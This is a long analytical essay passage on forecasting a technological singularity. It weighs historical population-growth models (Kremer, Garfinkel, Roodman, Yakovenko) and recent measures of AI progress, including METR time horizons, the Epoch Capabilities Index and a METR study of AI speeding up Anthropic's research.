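Nobody knows when a singularity would happen, so there is no known date after which forecasts stop applying. If the chance of one is 2% each year, a forecast that assumes none has an 82% chance of still applying after ten years, 49% after 35 years and 22% after 75, so its value declines gradually. A planner can still use a population projection for the 2080s by treating it as conditional on nothing transforming human life first. Such forecasts are less useful the nearer and more certain the singularity is, so the argument that forecasting is useless applies most strongly to people who confidently name an early date.

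In the email debate, Vinge ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely scenario, followed by one with no singularity because programmers never learn to manage very complex software. These outcomes are opposites, so the ranking offered little to a reader who wanted a single prediction. But in his replies to the symposium, Vinge also described signs of which was coming. If the effectiveness of software grew only with the logarithm of hardware power, large projects would keep ending in disaster. If engineers instead turned to biological, non-deterministic methods, a singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms.

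Engineers did turn to such methods, roughly when Vinge suggested they would. From about 2012, much of AI research moved to neural networks, which developers train instead of programming rule by rule. This shows that someone who believed forecasting fails beyond a singularity could still make an informed forecast about the years before it. It does not establish that a singularity is coming, because Vinge was guessing that these methods would lead to one.

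His other signs were harder to check. In 1993 he expected automation to reach increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. He thought such ideas had taken decades to become commonplace in the mid-1960s but took about eighteen months by 1993, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

Some near-term forecasts do not depend on what new abilities AI gains. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At a fourfold yearly drop, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and about $1,000 in ten. Even if the trend lasts only five more years, the cost will fall to about $1 million. They conclude that much of the mental work AI can already do is likely to become a cheap commodity, even if the most advanced systems stop improving.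 An early singularity could make this forecast obsolete, but until then it would help governments and companies plan.

Rough probabilities can be enough to decide whether to prepare for a break. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $50 million, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 2%. Two people who put the chance at 5% and 30% should both take it. If the precaution costs $10 million, it is worth taking only when the chance is above 20%, so the two should decide differently.

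This calculation assumes that the precaution works. If people could know nothing about what follows a singularity, they could not tell a helpful precaution from a harmful one. Vinge believed that people were free to influence how a singularity began, but he compared this to starting an avalanche, where the right nudge may not be clear. The problem is smaller for dangers that arise beforehand. Vinge imagined two states racing to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently, and each taking ever greater risks in the final hours. An agreement to slow that race could reduce the danger even if nobody knew how a superhuman mind would think.

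## Whether historical data can identify a hyperbola

A hyperbola can predict the date of a singularity only if past growth was hyperbolic. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) charts the world economy's doubling time, which follows almost a straight line for most of history. If extended, the line would reach zero in the early twenty-first century. Hanson's growth modes describe the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them.

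The hyperbolic and phased accounts of growth both include very fast growth after 1700, so data from recent centuries do little to separate them. They differ most over the farming era before that. If growth was hyperbolic, its rate should have risen throughout that era because the population was rising, whereas if growth came in phases, the average rate should have stayed about the same until industry arrived. Choosing between the accounts therefore depends on the oldest and least reliable figures in the record.

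### Where the ancient figures come from

For most of history, nobody counted most of the world's people. A few states counted their own subjects, and a Chinese census of AD 2 recorded nearly 60 million. Historians have to infer the population everywhere else.

| Dataset | Coverage | Basis of the early figures |
|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones, *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) | Population from ancient times to the 1970s | Scattered counts and the two compilers' judgement |
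| HYDE, a Dutch environmental database | Population from 10,000 BC | Earlier compilations, including the atlas |
| Gapminder | Population from 1800 | Historical estimates |
| United Nations and World Bank | Population since 1950 and 1960 | Censuses, surveys and registers |
| DeLong; Maddison | World output | Population multiplied by an assumed income per person |

The atlas matters most because so much other work uses it. According to Long Now, prominent economists such as Daron Acemoglu and Oded Galor rely heavily on its estimates. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane attacks this practice in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, describing the atlas's figures for years before 1500 as "little more than guesses" for most countries. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from their view of the local economy, so anyone who uses their population estimates to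 measure economic growth is partly measuring that view.

Historical population estimates have wide margins of error. Estimates of the world's population in AD 1 range from the atlas's 170 million to 300 million or more. Even for 1788, estimates of Australia's population differ by a factor of five.

An error in one population estimate changes the calculated growth rates both before and after that date. The atlas gives populations of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Average growth was therefore 0.037% a year before AD 1 and 0.061% after it, which looks like acceleration. If the true figure for AD 1 was 50% higher, the rates were 0.042% and 0.034%, so growth slowed.

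### Testing the farming era on its own

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed this evidence, including archaeological data that he believed economists had not yet analysed. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer's figures for 4000, 3000, 2000 and 1000 BC are 7, 14, 27 and 50 million, which is close to one doubling every thousand years. This pattern looks more like a rule of thumb than four separate estimates, so a curve fitted to the figures may only reproduce the assumption behind them.

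Garfinkel's main test used the equation

(dP/dt)/P = aP^b

where P is population and a is a constant. The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate, so b is the growth exponent r minus 1: zero for exponential growth, above zero for a singularity, and 1 in Kremer's simplest model.

Garfinkel started with the data from 10,000 BC and added later figures one at a time. Until he reached about 1750, he could not distinguish b from zero, though it was clearly below 1. With data up to 1700, the range for b was roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

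The early figures cover much longer intervals than the later ones, so he also weighted each figure by the length of its interval. With these weights, b was clearly above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of a single interval, 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming was beginning. When he removed that interval, b was again indistinguishable from zero until around the industrial revolution.

In the atlas's figures, the population grows only from 4 million to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BC. Without those five thousand years, average growth before AD 1 rises from 0.037% to 0.071% a year, which is faster than the 0.061% of the next fifteen centuries. So growth sped up after AD 1 if the comparison starts in 10,000 BC, before farming, but slowed if it starts in 5000 BC, after farming had begun.

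Garfinkel pointed out that including the industrial revolution makes b positive under either account. Suppose the population did not grow before 1700 and then grew at a steady 2% a year. The growth rate would have been lower when the population was smaller, so the test would give a b clearly above zero, even though the growth rate was constant within each period. Kremer's estimate of b close to 1 for the whole record is therefore weak evidence for a hyperbola.

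Archaeological data offer a partial check. Researchers date charcoal, human remains and other deposits from a region and use the number from each period as a guide to the region's population at the time, after correcting for the loss of older deposits. Most of the resulting graphs show a large, concentrated surge, often followed by a flat or falling population. The researchers usually attribute the surge to the start of intensive farming. This pattern fits separate growth phases better than a smooth curve, but Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that such data are useless for this purpose.

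He concluded that there was very little empirical support for a hyperbola before the industrial revolution, and that people know little about growth in that period. This lack of knowledge weakens both accounts. His range for b includes both zero and 0.4, and a value of 0.4 would mean a finite-time singularity.

### One noisy process or a change of phase

Replying under Garfinkel's post, Christiano accepted that the data for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too poor to use, but disagreed about what that implied. He argued that without decisive data, people have to rely on what seemed plausible beforehand, and he found one randomly varying acceleration simpler than three exponentials with two jumps, which need more adjustable numbers. He also thought the three exponentials were a terrible fit for the better data since 1500, because growth kept rising across those centuries instead of jumping once.

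Garfinkel answered that a change of phase could take centuries and need not look like two exponentials joined. European voyages also brought potatoes and maize to the Old World, where farmers grew them on land that did not suit wheat or rice. He thought the population surge that followed was partly a one-off event that hides any underlying trend.

His sympathy for phases came more from economic history than from the figures. Britain led in invention while China, with about thirty times as many people, made little technological progress. This was already an objection to Kremer's theory, and it seemed to him to fit a change of phase better. Pre-industrial economies also got nearly all their energy from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and this limited the energy available until economies began using fossil fuels.

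A defender of the hyperbola can treat Britain's lead as chance. Christiano considered a few centuries a small random difference at this scale, and thought China might well have industrialized within about another 500 years. When Roodman reran his model of world output from 10,000 BC with its fitted parameters, growth took off before AD 1 in roughly a quarter of the runs, according to Garfinkel. This answers the objection about Britain, but if the model allows takeoffs thousands of years apart, the one history we have can hardly contradict it.

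Roodman replied that Garfinkel had often tested the wrong claim. A b below 1 counts against Kremer's exact model, but any b above 0 still gives a singularity, and Roodman's estimate for world output was about 0.55. Garfinkel accepted this criticism. Roodman also objected that comparing curves means little unless each comes with a precise account of its errors. If a curve is wrong, the data tend to fall on the same side of it many times in a row, and Kremer had checked for such runs.

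But Roodman was also open to the idea that growth came in phases, because growth during the industrial revolution was faster than his model predicted. When fitted to data up to 1700, the model gave only about a 10% chance of output being as high as it was in 1820. This is some evidence against the model, but not enough to reject it by the usual standards.

The economic historian Anton Howes added that figures for total output might hide acceleration. Most of the economy in 1300 was farming, so even a great improvement in manufacturing would barely have changed the total. Progress could have been speeding up in small sectors for centuries without showing in the figures that researchers were fitting.

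Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. "Ambiguous" seems right for the centuries before 1700. The dispute also matters more for predicting when growth will speed up than for judging how likely it is to do so. Garfinkel thought that two past jumps alone would suggest a better than even chance of at least one more. But without a hyperbola, someone who expects a third jump has no t* from which to predict its date.

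### Yakovenko's two curves

The physicist Victor Yakovenko revisited the 1960 doomsday formula in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) and found elements of both accounts. He used newer population data, covering 10,000 BC to 2023, from HYDE, Gapminder and the World Bank.

| Period | How the population grew | t* |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BC | Exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years | Too distant to affect growth |
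| 3000 BC to 1700 | Gradually faster than exponentially | 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | Close to a hyperbola | 2030 |
| Since 2000 | More slowly than the hyperbola | None, with a peak predicted for 2030 |

One equation covers the first two rows:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

N is the population, and T and C are constants. The first term alone would give exponential growth, and the second alone would give a hyperbola with r = 2. While the population is small, the first term is larger and growth looks exponential. The two terms are equal at 390 million people, which the fitted curve reached in 1191. Growth therefore speeds up gradually without any change in how people behave.

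After 1700 the same equation needs new constants. The two fitted curves cross in 1693, where annual population growth jumps from about half a million people to more than two million. So Yakovenko's fit shows both acceleration before industry, as Kremer's theory requires, and a break, as the phase account requires. The break makes t* 1,100 years earlier. An observer in 1650 with perfect data would have predicted a singularity in the fourth millennium.

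Yakovenko attributes the break to industry and fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. The timing counts against this explanation, since coal mattered little to the world economy before the nineteenth century, as Garfinkel noted in his exchange with Christiano. New crops and wider trade fit the date better. HYDE gives figures only once a century before 1700, so the data cannot place a break in the 1690s with any precision.

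For the years since 2000, Yakovenko replaces the time left, t* − t, with

√((t* − t)² + τ²)

where τ is 32 years. Far from t* this hardly changes the hyperbola, but near t* the expression can't fall below 32 years, so the population peaks instead of becoming infinite. He predicts a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030 and a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062.

The formula is symmetrical about t*, so the decline after 2030 mirrors the rise before it. No data from the years after the peak support that half of the curve. The formula predicts that growth will slow to about 0.4% a year in 2026, but the population is already growing about twice as fast and, at roughly 8.3 billion, has passed the predicted maximum. Yakovenko wrote that a delay of a decade or two would not alter his main findings. That may be true of his claim that hyperbolic growth has ended, but allowing for such a delay leaves little reason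 to trust 2030 as the date of the peak.

### How far the date moves

Yakovenko's way of finding t* is easy to reproduce. If N = C/(t* − t), then

1/N = (t* − t)/C

so 1/N falls along a straight line and reaches zero at t*. With N in billions, the atlas's figures make 1/N equal to 1.64 in 1700 and 0.62 in 1900. It fell by about 0.0051 a year, and at that rate the remaining 0.62 would take another 120 years, which puts t* in about 2020.

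The table gives the best-fitting straight line for five periods, using the atlas up to 1900 and the United Nations from 1950.

| Years fitted | Population (billions) | t* |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 500, 1000, 1500 | 0.17, 0.19, 0.265, 0.425 | 2537 |
| 1700, 1800, 1900 | 0.61, 0.90, 1.625 | 2019 |
| 1950, 1960, 1970, 1980, 1990 | 2.49, 3.02, 3.69, 4.45, 5.33 | 2023 |
| 1980, 1990, 2000, 2010, 2020 | 4.45, 5.33, 6.17, 7.02, 7.89 | 2070 |
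| 2000, 2010, 2020 | 6.17, 7.02, 7.89 | 2091 |

The second and third rows are the best evidence here for a hyperbola, because they share no figures yet give dates only four years apart. The agreement is not perfect, since the figures for 1900 and 1950 alone give 2044, but a curve unrelated to the real pattern would be unlikely to give such close dates.

The other rows show how much t* depends on the choice of years. In the first row, t* is also very sensitive to errors in the population estimates. That row uses only the figures for AD 1 and 1500, which give a t* of about 2500. If there were 255 million people in AD 1 instead of 170 million, t* would be about 3750.

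The midpoints of the periods in the last two rows are ten years apart, but t* moves 21 years later. If growth were truly hyperbolic, t* would have stayed the same. Smith and Moore (2004), in *World Population Growth*, observed that historical data predict well only while the behaviour behind them stays the same.

These fits all assume r = 2. Letting the exponent vary makes the date even less certain, because a different exponent can compensate for a later t*. Johansen and Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 using singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. Yakovenko reports that the best exponents were equivalent to r of about 2.14, 1.99 and 1.88, respectively. He thought these were close enough to 2 that scatter in the data could explain the differences. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online demonstration of the 1960 model, gives a date of around 2100 as another reasonably good fit.

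A deeper problem is that an ordinary exponential, which never reaches infinity, fits the figures from 1950 to 1990 better than the hyperbola does. Steady growth of 1.9% a year from the 1950 figure comes within about 1.5% of every later figure in that period, while the hyperbola with t* in 2023 is 6% too high for 1990. From 1700 to 1900 the hyperbola fits better, with errors of around 1%, while an exponential through the first and last figures is 11% too high for 1800.

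### Why a finite record leaves the question open

Better data would not fully solve this problem, because historical records cover only the values a quantity has already reached, and Ord's test for a singularity also depends on all larger values.

Suppose we have perfect measurements of a quantity while it rises from 1 to 10. It grows at 1% a year at size 1, 2% at size 2 and so on, up to 10% at size 10. This is exactly a hyperbola with r = 2, and the climb takes 90 years. Those 90 years of data would be the same whether the pattern then continues, and the quantity reaches infinity ten years later, or the growth rate stays at 10%, and the quantity never reaches infinity.

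Growth that looks exponential can also turn hyperbolic. If a quantity has grown at a steady 10% a year from size 1 to size 10, and its growth rate then starts to rise in proportion to its size, it reaches infinity ten years later. A forecaster can rule out either continuation only by assuming a form for the equation, and that assumption has to come from knowledge of what causes the growth.

Ord still sees some value in measurements. If doubling a quantity has more than doubled its yearly gain, that is some evidence for a singularity, and if the gain has less than doubled, that is some evidence against one. World population now gives strong evidence against a singularity. It has more than doubled since the late 1960s, but the yearly gain is still about 70 million people. Over that range the measured exponent is close to 0, the value for linear growth.

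Noise makes a hyperbola even harder to identify when the exponent is close to 1. Exponents of 0.95 and 1.05 give almost the same curve over any short period, but only the larger one reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord therefore suggests also tracking how the measured exponent changes over time. For population, it fell from around 2 to around 0 within a lifetime. A single fit to the whole record would average out this change.

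### Evidence that could separate the models

Better archaeology could help, because the accounts imply very different patterns of growth in the farming era. In the atlas, population rose about thirtyfold between 3000 BC and 1500. The growth rate should also have risen thirtyfold if r = 2, or six- to sevenfold with Roodman's exponent of 1.55. If farming was a single phase, the rate should hardly have risen. Even crude data could reveal differences that large, provided the errors were not all in the same direction. Christiano doubted that archaeological deposits meet this condition, since people who change how they live also change what they leave behind. He thought the long population series for China was the only one in Garfinkel's review that could provide evidence on its own.

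Roodman's hyperbola includes random shocks that build on one another, but the usual exponential models do not. Researchers could compare the models more fairly by adding the same kind of shocks to a phase model, fitting both to early data, and checking which one assigned a higher probability to what happened next. Roodman knew of no simple set of equations that produces growth in phases, but Garfinkel pointed to two-sector models in which industry overtakes farming once technology reaches a certain level.

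The next few decades will provide the most reliable data. If world output is growing at 3% a year and returns to a hyperbola with r = 1.55, growth should reach about 3.6% after ten years and 4.5% after twenty. Growth varies by more than a percentage point from one year to the next, so ten years would probably be too short to detect the rise, but twenty might be enough. If growth were still 3% or lower after twenty years, this hyperbola would be very hard to defend. A rise to 4.5% would count against steady growth, but it would fit a hyperbola and the start of a new phase equally well.

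## Whether AI progress is now faster than exponential

Ancient population figures are too poor to show whether growth was hyperbolic, but AI researchers have much better records. They know when each system came out and can test old and new systems on the same tasks, so they can check whether the doubling time of AI capability is constant or shrinking.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It tracks the time horizon, the measure that the AI 2027 forecasters projected. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and for most tasks the length is the average time of those who succeed. Each AI system then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve for how the system's chance of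 success falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

A two-hour time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works on them. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that the system has an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

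In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The doubling time depends heavily on which models the fit includes.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

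The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend since 2023 steeper, although the models had not changed. METR considers the new set better but thinks it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and the horizon had doubled about eight times since the start of 2024, so the correction would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

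A more serious problem is that METR is running out of hard tasks. To measure a system's horizon, it needs some tasks that the system can do and some that it can't. The new set has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that no later update had been logged by 6 October. The series therefore provides little evidence about the period in which an acceleration would be most interesting.

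### A rising rate or one step up

The shrinking doubling times in METR's table could come from a single increase in speed as well as from super-exponential growth, in which the rate keeps rising. Suppose the time horizon doubled every 280 days until the start of 2024 and every 89 days afterwards. With evenly spaced models up to the end of 2025, a fit from 2019 would give a doubling time of 196 days, a fit from 2023 would give 108, and a fit from 2024 would give 89. The doubling time falls because the later fits include less of the slow period. METR's middle figure is 131, so the match is not exact.

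More precise measurements of the most recent models might show whether AI progress is now faster than exponential. The table gives the values that Metavert took from METR's data, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
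| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon at a 50% success rate doubled in about two months, but at 80% it rose by only 6%. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd placed Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50%, well within the margin of error, and on or slightly below it at 80%. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) thought the Opus 4.6 result had done much to make progress seem to be accelerating, and that the acceleration might be a statistical artefact. That was a fair reading in April, because even if the estimate for Opus 4.5 is taken as exact, the interval for Opus 4.6 allows a doubling time of anywhere from three weeks to almost two years.

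When METR compared curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted their horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That counts against a hyperbola over the whole period, but most of the models behind the 89-day figure came out near the end of it or later. For models released since 2023 alone, a constant doubling time, a shrinking one and even a curve that levels off all fit about equally well. In January, one of the main researchers behind the series complained that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026).

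The Epoch Capabilities Index is a separate check because it combines scores from many benchmarks instead of relying on one set of tasks. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, found that it and several other measures clearly accelerated in 2024. It estimated that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, it later put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index therefore sped up once and has risen at a nearly constant rate since.

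Progress that is linear on this index can be exponential by other measures. The index gives each AI system a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. As with Elo ratings in chess, adding a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. Suppose a system starts at 50% on some benchmark and each equal gain on the index doubles its odds. Its score then rises to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. As the index rises in a straight line, the percentage score levels off but the odds grow exponentially. According to Todd, results on METR's tasks correlate well with Anthropic's version of the index, so a straight line on the index should correspond roughly to a constant doubling time for the time horizon.

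On this evidence, the 2024 speed-up was a step from one exponential to a faster one. A plausible cause is the release of reasoning models, which Epoch AI notes happened at about the same time. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can raise the rate of progress once without causing it to keep rising. Other methods could follow, as successive computing technologies did in Kurzweil's account, but the index doesn't show when the next would arrive. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

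### Why a horizon might go to infinity

AI 2027 gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, although the data had not settled whether growth was faster than exponential. titotal objects that such a curve crosses any threshold by a fixed date. The table illustrates this with a threshold of around 125 years, the horizon at which the AI Futures Project's later model expects an AI could fully automate coding. It starts from a horizon of 16 hours and counts 2,000 working hours to a year.

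| How the horizon doubles | Years until it reaches 125 years | Years if the threshold is 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Every 197 days | 7.5 | 12.9 |
| Every 89 days | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| In 89 days, then 10% faster each time | 1.9 | 2.2 |

With shrinking doubling times, the difficulty of full automation hardly affects the predicted date. A forecaster who is unsure of the threshold by a factor of a thousand is unsure of the date by only about four months. Such precision would be remarkable, and it comes entirely from the assumed 10% shrinkage. The corrections that the forecasters made after titotal's critique moved their date but could not supply evidence for the shape of the curve.

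There is a reasonable argument that doubling times will shrink somewhat, though. Todd reports that many people expect time horizons to eventually grow super-exponentially, because the planning and error correction needed for tasks lasting several weeks should also work for tasks lasting several months. If so, each doubling requires fewer new skills than the last, just as a person who can manage a six-month project needs few new skills to manage a twelve-month one.

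Ord compares the time horizon to the time a machine runs between mistakes, which gives another reason to take such a curve seriously but also makes the curve less dramatic. Suppose an AI system makes fatal mistakes at a constant average rate per hour of human work it replaces, and developers reduce that rate by the same amount every year.

| Year | Fatal mistakes per hour | Success on a one-hour task | 50% time horizon |
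|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 90% | 6.9 hours |
| 1 | 0.08 | 92% | 8.7 hours |
| 2 | 0.06 | 94% | 12 hours |
| 3 | 0.04 | 96% | 17 hours |
| 4 | 0.02 | 98% | 35 hours |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | infinite |

The last column is an exact hyperbola with r = 2, even though success on a one-hour task rises by a steady two percentage points a year. The acceleration comes entirely from the choice of measure. If developers instead halved the rate of mistakes at regular intervals, the horizon would double at regular intervals and never become infinite.

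An infinite time horizon would still be a considerable achievement, but it would not require unlimited intelligence. Ord points out that it would mean only that the system could do the kind of tasks METR uses, at any length, without failing. The system might still be poor at learning from few examples, continuing to learn after its release or being creative. Another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. Ord also doubts that a rising horizon would by itself make each generation of AI arrive faster, because the horizon is a duration, not a speed.

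So the AI 2027 curve could be roughly right about time horizons without describing an intelligence explosion. It could also be wrong without any slowdown in AI. If the rate of mistakes in the example levelled off at 0.005 an hour, the horizon would stop at about 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. To tell which outcome to expect, forecasters would need to measure how often AI fails at long tasks and why. METR can't do that with five measured human times.

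### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on AI speeding up AI research, and public test scores provide little evidence of whether it does. The best evidence so far comes from a METR investigation from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

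METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader judgement was less precise, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result is hard to attribute to wishful thinking.

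This seems to conflict with the nearly straight line on Epoch AI's index. Part of the explanation is that METR could include unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. Without the newest internal models, the estimate was about 1.7. Anthropic also uses its own version of the index. One company's progress can speed up while the industry's best score rises steadily, for example if that company had been behind.

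The baseline for METR's comparison starts in March 2024, so the slower period before reasoning models cannot explain the result. Progress appears to have sped up in 2024 and then, at Anthropic, again in late 2025. Two increases within two years are better evidence than one that the rate keeps rising, but they could also be separate one-time increases. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. A one-time increase would produce this pattern of a line that is straight before and after a bend, and one year of data with such a wide interval is not enough to determine whether the slope is still increasing.

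The cause of the increase matters more than its exact shape. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thought these could not explain why it had lasted. If the estimate is right, the feedback loop that Good imagined in the 1960s has started to have a measurable effect, with people still in charge of it. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

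People outside Anthropic can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress during the baseline period may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic considers the loop serious once AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports that the company said in August that it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR's results put the company very close to it. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought the company had probably already crossed the threshold. The range of 1.3 to 3 is consistent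 with either view, and the answer also depends on whether progress from other causes counts.

### Surveys, automated research and speed

Anthropic's other measures give larger numbers but are weaker evidence. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. In an extrapolation by Todd, quoted by thezvi, Claude leads the research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The share can't keep doubling, since two more doublings would take it past 100%. So this curve could at most indicate when people stop leading the research, not how fast research would go afterwards.

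Anthropic's staff also estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because they came from informal polls that people answered with little effort and because one person's speedup is not the same as the company's. The figures of 12 and 1.9 may be consistent. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. Further gains would then depend mostly on the half that AI had not sped up, which is the bottleneck described in the earlier discussion of automated tasks.

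In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticized this kind of evidence, judging that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the size and framing of a staff survey, and to an argument that overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. By November, METR was reporting such a speedup.

Results from a public experiment are more modest. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR asked AI agents to improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8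 by about 1.5%. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup, so the best agents were worth using only on small budgets.

The test was hard because the volunteers had already found the easy improvements, and The Decoder notes that newer models could get different results. The test is still useful because it measures improvement in AI per dollar of research, which the loop depends on. A system that saves programmers time on routine work could be rated highly in a survey but contribute little to that improvement.

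It is still unclear whether the loop is strong enough for a singularity. METR found no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of them several times during the investigation and was not confident in its conclusion. Even in the earlier equations for fully automated research, cases with and without a singularity were hard to tell apart after one year. Anthropic's research is only partly automated and its measured speed-up is very uncertain, so a year of faster progress is compatible with either case.

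### Real work and the wider economy

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasters track the wrong numbers. Benchmarks use tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, whereas real work is messier. Naam compared the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. He concludes that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening.

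By contrast, thezvi considers the acceleration at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Both views could be right, because a company can improve its models twice as fast on well-specified tasks while the length of the longest messy project it can safely give them barely changes. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test.

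Naam's evidence covers only a few months, and much of it comes from one company whose mix of tasks may have changed. But it is strong evidence that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do two days of a researcher's job. It is weaker evidence against the feedback loop, because AI can speed up research by helping with many short tasks even if it can't complete long ones.

An intelligence explosion that transformed human affairs would eventually appear in economic statistics. Nordhaus tested American data for signs of one approaching, such as rising productivity growth and a growing share of income going to the owners of capital as machines take over people's work. Most of his tests counted against it. His data predate today's AI systems, so they can't show whether those systems have changed the trend, and faster research at one company would barely affect national figures.

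Even a large change would take years to confirm. Suppose productivity growth normally varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year, and its average rose from 2% to 3% a year. An economist would need about nine years of data before the new average was two standard errors above the old rate.
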